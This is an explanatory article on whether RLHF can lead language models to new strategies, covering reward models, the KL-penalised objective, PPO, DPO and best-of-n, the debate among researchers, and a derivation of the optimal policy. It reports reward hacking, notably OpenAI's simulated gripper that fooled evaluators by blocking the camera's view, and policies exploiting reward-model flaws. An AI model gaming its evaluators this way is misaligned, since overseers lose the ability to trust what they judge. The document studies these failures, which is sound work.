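# Exploration and novelty in language-model training from human preferences

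## What is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what counts as exploration in it?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgments about its responses. People, or increasingly other AI models, compare responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and a training algorithm then makes responses like the chosen ones more likely. The method suits goals that are easier to judge than to define. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful explanation, but most readers can tell which of two explanations helped them more. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), Christiano and colleagues applied RLHF to Atari video games in 2017, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models in 2019. It became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

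Whether training from human preferences can lead a model to strategies it would not otherwise use depends on which responses the model generates during training and on who or what scores them.

### The training sequence

A *base model* is trained only to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Lambert's RLHF Book shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then produced a run of other politicians' names and scraps that look like a web almanac. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave a usable answer, with Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, and stopped.

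Developers call everything after the base model *post-training*. It normally begins with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example responses. RLHF proper comes next. The standard historical example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI built from the base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps:

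1. The contractors wrote good responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such demonstrations.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs. A ranking of four yields 6 pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36. On these comparisons the team trained a *reward model*, a network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out a single number.
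3. The SFT model produced responses to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it so that its responses earned higher scores from the reward model. No person labelled anything in this step.

The team then asked contractors to compare the finished models on prompts from customers whose data wasn't used in training. The contractors preferred outputs from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt. They chose the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT over GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and about 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples. A separate group who had supplied no training data ranked the models similarly.

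The finding shows that people preferred the small model's outputs, not that the small model had more knowledge or ability than the large one. Reinforcement learning also accounts for only part of the improvement, since SFT alone beat GPT-3 prompted with worked examples.

### From comparisons to a score

To get from "A beat B" to a number, the reward model relies on a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$ for the scores of two responses to prompt $x$. The predicted probability that a judge prefers A is

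$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is $1/(1 + e^{-1}) = 1/1.368$, or about 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point at the average score of the contractors' demonstrations.

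Training adjusts the scores to make the judges' choices more probable. The loss on each comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the judge's choice. If A's score is 1 point higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose A and 1.31 if the judge chose B. The larger loss changes the two scores more.

The formula assumes that everyone's preferences fit on a single scale, so it cannot represent a group of judges who favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The data are also noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time (the match with the worked figure is a coincidence). The project's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they were trained on about 72% of the time, and those of other contractors about 70% of the time.

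### The objective, and three methods that pursue it

Reinforcement learning calls the thing under training a *policy*. Here the policy, $\pi$, is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen model, usually the SFT model from which training started. The standard objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

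The objective is the average reward for the policy's responses to prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$, minus β times the policy's Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model. This divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. If training makes a response ten times as likely as it was under the reference model, the penalty each time the policy produces it is β ln 10, or about 2.3β, which is 0.23 reward points at β = 0.1. If training raises a response's probability from one in a million to one in two, the penalty is about 13.1β each time. The penalty is negative for responses that become less likely, but its average over all the policy's responses is never below zero.

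A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024), which studies exploration, concentrates on small β because it lets the policy move far enough from the reference model to produce responses that may be new.

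*Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, learns by trial and error. The policy produces responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from each score. PPO then changes the network's weights so that responses that did better than expected become more likely and the rest less likely. The updated policy responds to the next batch, and the process repeats. Training with PPO alone made InstructGPT worse at several public language benchmarks, so the team mixed in some ordinary next-token training.

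*Best-of-n selection* does not change the model's weights. The model generates n responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. A response can be selected only if it is among the n samples, so its probability can increase by at most a factor of n. A small n therefore keeps the results close to the starting model's, much as a large β does in PPO. Developers can also fine-tune the model on the selected responses, which Lambert calls rejection sampling in his book.

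*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no separate reward model. It exploits the fact that the objective has an exact solution, which ties each response's reward to how much more likely the best policy makes it than the reference model does. Putting that relation into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that developers can apply to comparisons directly:

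$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ won the comparison, $y_l$ lost it, and σ is the function $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the winner's probability rises relative to the loser's, compared with the reference model. Lambert, who has built several models with DPO, estimates that it achieves roughly 80% or more of the final performance with far less cost and trouble.

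Standard DPO is *offline*, meaning that it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. *Online* training collects new comparisons as it goes. In Xie and colleagues' version, each round samples two responses from the current policy, a person or an AI judge labels the better one, and the pair is added to the dataset for the next update. InstructGPT has features of both. Its policy generated new text during PPO, but its reward model was trained on comparisons collected beforehand, mostly between outputs of SFT models. Xie and colleagues classify this recipe as offline because it gathers no new preferences during training.

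### Preference training among the other stages

By 2025, preference training had become one stage among several. The main addition is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains on an automatic check, such as a unit test or a known answer, instead of a preference judgment. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the name, kept the RLHF objective, and replaced the reward model with a verification function. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on post-training, gives the usual order as SFT, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

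Olmo 3 Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI, followed that order, with DPO as its preference stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at every stage. For the 7-billion-parameter version, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage had no KL penalty, so the formula above is a standard starting point that not every current system follows.

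Other recipes in 2026 vary the mixture:

- Meta's team describes a route in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) that runs from SFT through distillation (training on the output probabilities of a larger model) to a reinforcement learning stage that combines reward models, automatic checks and success at tasks. RLHF is one of several objectives there.
- The developers of *Limite 1B* (2026) ran a single pass of offline DPO after distillation, then alternated SFT with reinforcement learning.
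- The team behind *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) used RLVR in place of RLHF, because every prompt in their reinforcement learning data had a programmatic check and they did not want a reward model's noise in the training signal.
- The developers of *Rufus-Air* (2026) kept RLHF for open-ended requests, which no program can check. They chose it over offline DPO so that the reward would act on the policy's own current responses.

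The Rufus-Air team collected no new human labels. They scored every response with an existing open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and took only the prompts from an older dataset of human preferences. Lambert notes that much of what is called "human feedback" now comes from AI. Anyone making a claim about what human judgment can draw out of a model therefore has to check first whether humans judged the responses.

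### How a language model explores

Exploration means trying responses whose value is not yet known. Its opposite, exploitation, means repeating what has already scored well.

Lambert's book illustrates ordinary reinforcement learning with a thermostat that begins by switching a heater on and off at random and learns from the temperatures that follow. Random trial works because the thermostat has only two actions. A language model's action is a whole response, and there are too many possible responses for any training run to search at random. Muse Glimmer's vocabulary of 202,048 tokens, for example, allows about 10^530 different responses of 100 tokens, nearly all of them gibberish.

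At each step of a response, the network gives every token a probability, and the software draws one at random in proportion. This narrows the search, because tokens the model predicts as unlikely are rarely drawn. Two runs on the same prompt can still produce different responses, and in PPO or ordinary online DPO these random differences are the only source of new things to try. In the standard set-up, the prompt comes from a dataset and the response ends the episode, so no changing environment leads the policy into unfamiliar situations.

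Training can directly reward only the responses that the policy draws. Suppose the policy gives an excellent approach a probability of one in a thousand. Sixteen draws will include it about 1.6% of the time, and it takes about 693 draws to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. These odds can improve during training if the reward rises as responses get closer to the full approach. Responses that contain part of it can then become more common, and later draws may contain all of it.

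Xie and colleagues call this reliance on ordinary sampling *passive exploration*. *Deliberate exploration* adds an incentive to try uncertain or unusual responses, such as a bonus in the training objective. Practitioners have not generally treated exploration as the central difficulty in RLHF. Lambert, for example, describes the main challenge of RLHF as overoptimisation, and the main challenge of classical reinforcement learning as balancing exploration and exploitation.

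When the reward model is fixed, trying an unfamiliar response reveals only the reward model's score for it. Finding out whether a judge would like the response requires asking one, so a policy can try a wide range of responses without producing any new information about what people value.

### New compared with what?

A strategy can be new in the sense that the base model would not readily sample it, that the judges would not have thought of it themselves, or that it appears nowhere in human text.

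Suppose someone asks how to remove a ring from a swollen finger. Most responses suggest soap or cold water, but one explains how to pass the end of a thread under the ring, wind the rest tightly around the finger past the knuckle, and then unwind it from the ring's side so that the ring moves forward. A judge who has never heard of this method may still see that it is better than soap. The method is new to the judge, though first-aid guides already describe it. If the base model produces it once in 5,000 samples, a developer who draws a few dozen responses will almost certainly not see it. Training that made it the usual answer would greatly change the model's behaviour, even though the model could already produce it.

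Almost any paragraph-long response is a string that nobody has written before, so a comparison of wording makes the human-text baseline trivial to meet. The comparison has to be between strategies, which means someone must decide when two responses use the same one.

Whether a base model "readily" produces an output depends on the prompt and on how many times the model is sampled. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell from 85% to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples, so prompting alone recovered part of the gain. Ouyang and colleagues also show a question about a piece of code that InstructGPT answered. In the sample they print, GPT-3 added multiple-choice options instead of answering, but they note that it answers the question about half the time.

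SFT complicates the comparison further. The examples that taught Olmo 3 Think to reason came from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If the finished model uses a method that its base model never produced, imitation of those two models may fully explain it. Xie and colleagues measure novelty relative to the reference model and the preference data, a later starting point than the base model. To credit preference training with a new strategy, we also need to check that the strategy is rare in samples from the SFT model, not only the base model.

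## Why do researchers disagree about whether human judgments can produce new strategies?

Preference training needs a model to produce a good strategy and whoever scores it to recognise that it is good. Sceptics and optimists disagree mostly about the scoring. Sceptics often argue from board games, especially Go, because programs have found strategies there that the best human players had missed.

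### Go judged by impressions

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, learned Go by playing games and adjusting itself to favor moves that led to wins. It later beat the best human players. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, asked in *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024) what would have happened if DeepMind had used RLHF instead.

In Karpathy's version, people compare pairs of board positions and pick the one they prefer. Developers train a reward model on perhaps 100,000 of these choices, and the program then learns to play moves that lead to high-scoring positions, without using the game's result. Karpathy thinks this "would not have led anywhere too interesting", partly because people can misjudge who is winning. The worse problem, in his view, is that the reward model will by accident give very high scores to some positions unlike any in its training data, and reinforcement learning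 will soon find them. He describes the same failure in language models, where a policy trained for too long may answer many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model happens to score it highly. Adding such cases to the training data doesn't solve the problem because the policy then finds others, so developers stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

Neither reason concerns exploration, because the imagined program can try any legal move any number of times. Suppose it tries a strange move that improves its chances of winning, but only 30% of raters prefer the resulting position to the one after the usual move. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the position after the strange move scores about 0.85 points lower (the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3), so training steers the program away from it. Trying the move more often would make the program avoid it more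 reliably.

Human raters may be more useful than Karpathy suggests. A reward model learns from many people, and errors that differ between raters partly cancel out. If each of 101 raters independently picks the stronger position 60% of the time, the majority picks it about 98% of the time. A program trained on their judgments might therefore outplay the average rater. But mistakes that most raters share do not cancel out, and raters are likely to share mistakes about a strategy that nobody had thought of before.

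Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown "actual" reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain at scale. RLVR has since become a normal training stage, but no program can check the examples he gave of the difficulty, which were jokes, summaries and slightly ambiguous technical questions. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's bearish on reinforcement learning*, he later became less optimistic about reinforcement learning for language models in general, though he still wanted models to test their choices in controlled environments.

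### Judging an action before its consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make a more general version of the objection. They use the term "human prejudgement" for cases where an expert rates an action without seeing its consequences, as when a doctor grades a model's health advice by reading it. Relying on such ratings, they write, "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling", because the agent cannot discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure an action's consequences, such as a student's exam scores for a language tutor or a material's measured strength for a system that designs materials.

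Silver and Sutton object to human judgments made before the result is known, but people can also supply grounded rewards by judging the result itself. In Silver and Sutton's example, someone who eats a cake and reports whether it was tasty is measuring a consequence, while an expert who approves the recipe after reading it is prejudging. They also suggest that users' satisfaction could adjust how a reward function combines its other measurements.

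The gap between reading a response and experiencing its consequences varies by task. A joke is mostly meant to amuse its reader, so a judge who reads one experiences most of its effect directly. A judge who reads a treatment plan for back pain has to predict whether it will work. A contractor who ranks answers to a customer's question is in between, because she can tell how clear each answer is but not whether it solved the customer's problem. If Silver and Sutton are right that human judgment limits the strategies a model can discover, that limit should be low for medical or business advice and hard to detect for jokes.

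Later in the essay, they go further and write that agents trained by human-centred methods cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. That doesn't follow from their argument about underappreciated strategies. A judge needs to be able to appreciate a method, as with the thread and the stuck ring, but doesn't need to know it already.

Silver and Sutton draw their evidence from systems with grounded rewards. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program from DeepMind, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. These results are good reasons to use grounded rewards where they exist. But Silver and Sutton do not compare either system with an otherwise identical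 one trained on human approval, so the examples provide little evidence about the limits of training on approval.

### Opponents and judges

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses another imaginary Go program to distinguish human involvement from human approval. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but Byrnes imagines a version that plays every training game against someone hired through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid jobs. These players range from beginners to experts. The program doesn't imitate them or take their advice. It learns to exploit weaknesses in their play, including with odd strategies they would never have thought of.

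In RLHF, by contrast, a judge who wants more of some behaviour picks the response that has more of it. Byrnes points out that the hired players would find it hard to encourage a particular behaviour. They would have to wait until the program did it and then start losing on purpose, which changes nothing if the program is already certain to win. It is also unclear how badly they should play when the program does almost what they wanted, or how they could reward something that lasts a whole game, such as a cautious style.

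On Byrnes's account, the drawback of that easy control is that judges get what they already had in mind. His contrast assumes that judges can tell whether they are getting it. But a policy in RLHF earns its reward by winning approval from a human judge, or from a reward model that stands in for one. If the judge makes a predictable mistake, the policy can learn to exploit it, much as the Go program exploits a weak opponent. The judge could then reward a strategy that she neither imagined nor wanted.

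### Recognising what one could not have written

Optimists point out that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. Xie and colleagues give the examples of proofs and programs, which are often much easier to verify than to write correctly from scratch. They suggest that if a model keeps making new proposals and people keep labelling them, the model "could gradually push beyond the boundary of human capabilities".

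They qualify this hope by noting that existing methods need a great deal of human feedback and that passive exploration is unlikely to find a new and correct proof, so they designed an algorithm that explores deliberately. Human judgment is a further limit, because each round of training can improve the model's proposals but doesn't make the people who label them better judges. Progress can therefore continue past what these people could write themselves, but it will stall once they can't recognise which proposals are better.

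Xie and colleagues' hope is compatible with Silver and Sutton's ceiling, because people can recognise more good ideas than they can produce, but some good ideas would still look bad to them. Researchers still disagree about how many valuable strategies people could recognise but not produce, and the answer surely differs by subject. Checking a formal proof is mechanical, whereas even a clever reader can do little better than guess whether a ten-year business strategy will work from reading it.

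Karpathy accepts the optimists' premise. He says an average labeller will struggle to write a poem about paperclips but can pick a good one from a few candidates. He calls this the generator-discriminator gap and thinks it is one reason RLHF is useful, despite his criticisms of the method. His example also shows that the gain from this gap can be modest, because the labeller picks a poem that is better than she could have written but that the model had already produced.

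In *Llama 2* (2023), which describes a family of models that includes a chat assistant trained with RLHF, Meta's team argue that imitation limits a model to the writing ability of its most skilled annotators. When annotators compare responses instead, the model may try ways of writing that even the best of them would not have attempted. Annotators can still say which response is better, as people who cannot paint can still criticise paintings. The team "posit" that RLHF is fundamentally what drives language models' superior writing, which surpasses that of human annotators in certain tasks.

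Their own results give this conjecture mixed support. Human annotators supplied more than 1.4 million comparisons. The team took each pair of responses from different versions of the model and varied the randomness of the sampling, so that annotators would see a wider range. It also collected new comparisons as the model changed. This gave annotators a fair chance to notice good writing that they would not have produced.

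But the model was already writing good responses before RLHF began. The team fine-tuned it on 27,540 example responses, then compared its writing with the annotators' on 180 examples. They were surprised to find that the model's responses were often competitive with the handwritten ones. Imitation had therefore already brought the model much closer to the annotators' level, so testing the conjecture would require comparing how far the model surpassed them with and without RLHF.

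The team's account of the improvement also sounds more like selection than invention. Each annotator's writing varies in quality, and a model that imitates it learns the poor responses along with the good ones. According to the team, the reward model quickly learned to give the poor responses low scores, and the worst answers gradually disappeared. For most of the project they used only rejection sampling, which trains the model on its own highest-scoring responses. At first, each new version was trained only on samples from the one before, so small improvements could accumulate, but so could losses. The third version was worse than earlier ones at making lines of poetry rhyme, and the team fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions.

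### A backflip from 900 choices

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments on simulated robots and Atari games that test parts of both arguments. A person watched pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. Three reward networks learned from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent trained on their averaged score while the person continued to compare new clips. The system prioritised pairs on which the three networks disagreed, though in some tasks this worked worse than selecting pairs at random.

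The best-known result is a backflip by the Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers themselves judged 900 pairs of clips in less than an hour, and the Hopper learned to flip backwards, land upright and repeat, without a demonstration or a hand-written reward formula. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, reports about 70 hours of simulated practice. Separately, the team spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

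OpenAI's backflip experiment is good evidence that human judgments can produce new strategies. OpenAI counts the judges' choices as about 900 bits of feedback, roughly as much as a line and a half of typed text, and no choice specified what a joint or motor should do. The judges recognised better attempts, and the agent worked out the movements by trial and error. These movements were new to the agent, and probably none of the judges could have specified them, but the judges wanted a backflip from the start.

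Human judgment helped an agent explore in Enduro, a racing game. It is hard to pass other cars by driving randomly, so an agent trained on the game's score learned slowly. The human judges tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their choices outperformed the one trained on the score. In Q*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never cleared the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On most of the Atari games, human choices worked about as well as, or slightly worse than, automatic choices based on the true score. Each human-feedback result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

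The Enduro result need not conflict with Silver and Sutton's argument. The contractors' instructions were to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to consider only events they saw. Consequences such as overtaking a car or destroying an enemy ship are visible within seconds, so the contractors were mostly reporting outcomes, which is closer to tasting a cake than to approving its recipe.

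The team also tried collecting comparisons only at the beginning of training. Some agents in Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. In this experiment, an automatic judge with access to the true score made every comparison, so human error cannot explain the failure. The reward networks had learned from early, clumsy play and captured only part of what mattered later. Karpathy's worry about misleading scores applies even when every judgment is correct, though fresh comparisons during training reduce the problem.

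### The gripper that held nothing

OpenAI's post describes another result, which does not appear in the research paper. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only looked to evaluators as if it were holding the object. The team dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

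The post doesn't report how often this happened, but one case is enough to show that human approval can lead an agent to a strategy its judges had not asked for and were not looking for. The judges had the same role here as Byrnes's hired opponents, and their weakness was poor depth perception. A grounded reward, such as one based on whether the object rose when the arm did, would not have reinforced the trick.

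If judges can reward ideas they would not have had, some of those ideas will only make an answer look good. This complicates what optimists mean by success, because a judge may not be able to tell an unexpected clever solution from an unexpected deception until someone checks the result.

The white lines suggest that developers can raise the limit on what a system learns from human judges by helping those judges. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper, takes this view in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He describes the basic approach as people rating actions "based on how much we expect to like their consequences", which is very close to what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. The first difficulty he lists is evaluating consequences, which he hopes to make easier by giving judges better tools, including help from other AI systems.

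### Random movement and human text

The Hopper began with a randomly initialised network, so the backflip was new to it and must have been learned during training. In the robotics experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from this early random behaviour. A judge could still prefer one clip to another because the robot might tip backwards a little further in it. Each small preference made the next stage of the flip more likely to appear.

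A language model could not begin learning from human preferences with random output, because no judge could say which of two strings of random tokens is closer to a helpful explanation. Pretraining on human text solves this problem by supplying responses good enough to compare. Silver and Sutton argue that the strong expectations a model draws from human data also made it less necessary for the model to explore by trial and error.

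The same head start makes new strategies harder to find and harder to credit to preference training. A pretrained model's attempts already resemble things people write, so it will seldom produce an approach unlike anything in human text for a judge to approve. When a good approach does appear after RLHF, the model may have been able to use it before that training, which was not possible for the Hopper. The Hopper also had no reference model to stay close to, and it received a small bonus for keeping its actions varied because the team wanted more exploration while the learned reward was still changing.

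The simulator also mattered because it responded to every movement. The Hopper fell over when it pushed off badly, and it could be trained for 70 simulated hours while the judges worked for less than one. Nothing in standard RLHF shows whether a model's advice worked. A language model connected to a test suite or a web browser would be closer to the Hopper in this respect, whether its rewards came from people or from a program.

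For these reasons the backflip cannot settle the argument about language models. Christiano himself thinks people overestimate how much RLHF changes a system's behaviour compared with other training methods, and in 2023 he wrote that imitation worked nearly as well. This is an informed opinion rather than a measurement, but he had good reason to be impressed by RLHF.

### The questions inside the dispute

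"Can human judgments produce new strategies?" combines several questions that experiments could answer separately, and the answers may differ between poetry, medical advice and code:

- How often does the SFT model already produce the better strategy?
- Do judges prefer the better strategy when it appears? A direct test would show them good but unfamiliar solutions next to conventional ones, some with the consequences visible and some without.
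- Does the reward model agree with the judges about responses unlike those it learned from? Researchers can check by asking people to judge the unusual responses that it scores highly.
- Over many rounds, do small approved changes add up to a strategy that the starting model would almost never have produced, or does the policy settle on the best of what it could already do?
- Does the approved strategy work? Someone has to look behind the gripper, using a measure that played no part in the training.

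## What can training against a reward model change in a language model?

RLHF aims to maximize average reward minus a penalty for departing from the reference model. This objective has an exact solution, so one can use the reference model's probabilities and the rewards to calculate how common each response would become if training worked perfectly. Whether a rare strategy becomes common in practice depends on whether the optimal policy would use it often and whether real training would get that far.

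### The best policy for one prompt

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. The objective is then a sum over all possible responses:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the solution with a few lines of algebra. Taking $-\beta$ outside the sum gives

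$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

Since $r(y)/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, the two terms in the brackets combine into one:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator gives each response a weight, but the weights don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, $Z$, turns them into a probability distribution:

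$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Putting $Z\pi^*(y)$ in the denominator leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Training can't change $Z$, which depends only on the reference model and the rewards. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, the reference distribution multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and renormalised.

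A case with three responses and β = 1 shows the trade-off:

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Weight | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0 | 0.600 | 28% |
| B | 30% | 1 | 0.815 | 38% |
| C | 10% | 2 | 0.739 | 34% |

C has the highest reward, but B is slightly more common in the best policy because it started out three times as likely as C. This policy has an average reward of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a net score of 0.77. Staying with the reference model would give a reward of 0.50 with no penalty. Always answering C would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, which is worse than not training. If β falls to 0.5, C's share of the best policy rises to 66%.

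Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. But $Z$ cancels when we compare two responses:

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\; e^{(r(A)-r(B))/\beta}$$

DPO relies on this cancellation. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so developers can fit the policy to comparisons without knowing $Z$.

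### Training as an update on evidence

The solution has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well that hypothesis accounts for the evidence, then renormalises. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence for each response, and the best policy is the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the right way to understand RLHF.

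To interpret the reward as evidence, they introduce an imaginary yes-or-no observation about each text and set the probability of "yes" to $e^{r}$. A probability can't exceed 1, so the rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward ensures this without changing the best policy. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the best policy is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

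Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write two texts, one with a 90% probability of being inoffensive and the other with 30%. After the update, the first is three times as likely as the second. Lowering β to 0.1 has the effect of counting the same evidence ten times, as if ten independent checks had all passed the text, so the ratio becomes 3 to the power of 10, or 59,049.

The penalty is what makes this an update of a prior. As Korbak and colleagues show, without it the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among several that tie, however well the policy explores. The reference model's probabilities then have no effect on the destination, although they still determine what training is likely to sample. (The variety of a model's answers raises further questions about this objective.)

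The Bayesian reading supports the view that RLHF reshapes what a model already does, because every candidate response comes from the prior. But a response that the reference model almost never gives can become the usual one, just as a detective who thinks a suspect has a one-in-a-million chance of being guilty can become nearly certain of it after a DNA match.

### What one point of reward can do

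Suppose β is 0.1 and one type of response scores 1 point above all the others, which tie. Judges would prefer it to any of the others about 73% of the time. The best policy multiplies the odds of that type of response by $e^{1/0.1} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

If the reference model produces this type once in 10,000 responses, its odds are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 22,026 gives odds of about 2.2 to 1, or a probability of 69%. The same multiplication does much less for rarer types:

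| Starting probability | Probability in the best policy | Chance that 16 samples include it | Chance that a million samples include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 0.16% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a million | 2% | 0.0016% | 63% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.002% | 0.0000016% | 0.1% |

These results are very sensitive to β. At β = 0.05 the multiplier is about 485 million, and the one-in-a-billion type reaches 33%. At β = 1 the multiplier is only 2.7, so even the one-in-10,000 type stays below 0.03%. Doubling the gap between the rewards has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

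At β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million type of response must score 1.38 points higher than the alternatives to make up half of the best policy's output. That advantage corresponds to judges preferring it 80% of the time. The one-in-a-billion type needs an advantage of 2.07 points, which corresponds to 89%. In principle, then, the objective can make an extremely rare strategy common if judges like it a good deal more than the alternatives and the reward model reflects this. The reward model may not reflect it, because the comparisons used to train it may not have included anything like the rare response.

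### Finding the response

Training has to approximate the best policy from samples. If a response type has probability $s$, the chance that $n$ independent samples include it is $1-(1-s)^n$, which gives the last two columns of the table.

A million samples for one prompt is far more than developers normally draw. For InstructGPT's roughly 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts, it would have meant about 31 billion responses. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled models very heavily to find out which questions the models could ever answer, but they drew at most 16,384 responses to a question. That many samples would include the one-in-10,000 type of response 81% of the time, but the one-in-a-million type only 1.6% of the time.

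Rejection sampling can draw responses from the best policy, $\pi^*$, without any training. It draws a response from the reference model and keeps it with probability $e^{(r - r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Otherwise it discards the response and draws again. The responses it keeps follow $\pi^*$ exactly. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) includes a version of this procedure that first estimates the normalising constant from samples.

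In the one-in-a-million example, the procedure keeps every response of the special type and one in 22,026 of the rest. It takes about 21,600 draws to get one response that survives, and only 2% of the survivors are of the special type, so getting one of that type still takes a million draws on average. This would be a very slow way to run a chatbot, but it shows that the best policy is literally a filtered version of the reference model. That is why it matters so much that the starting model has good *coverage*, meaning that it already gives good responses a reasonable probability.

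Best-of-n selection has a tighter limit. Choosing the best of 16 responses raises the probability of the one-in-10,000 type to at most 0.16%, compared with 69% in the best policy.

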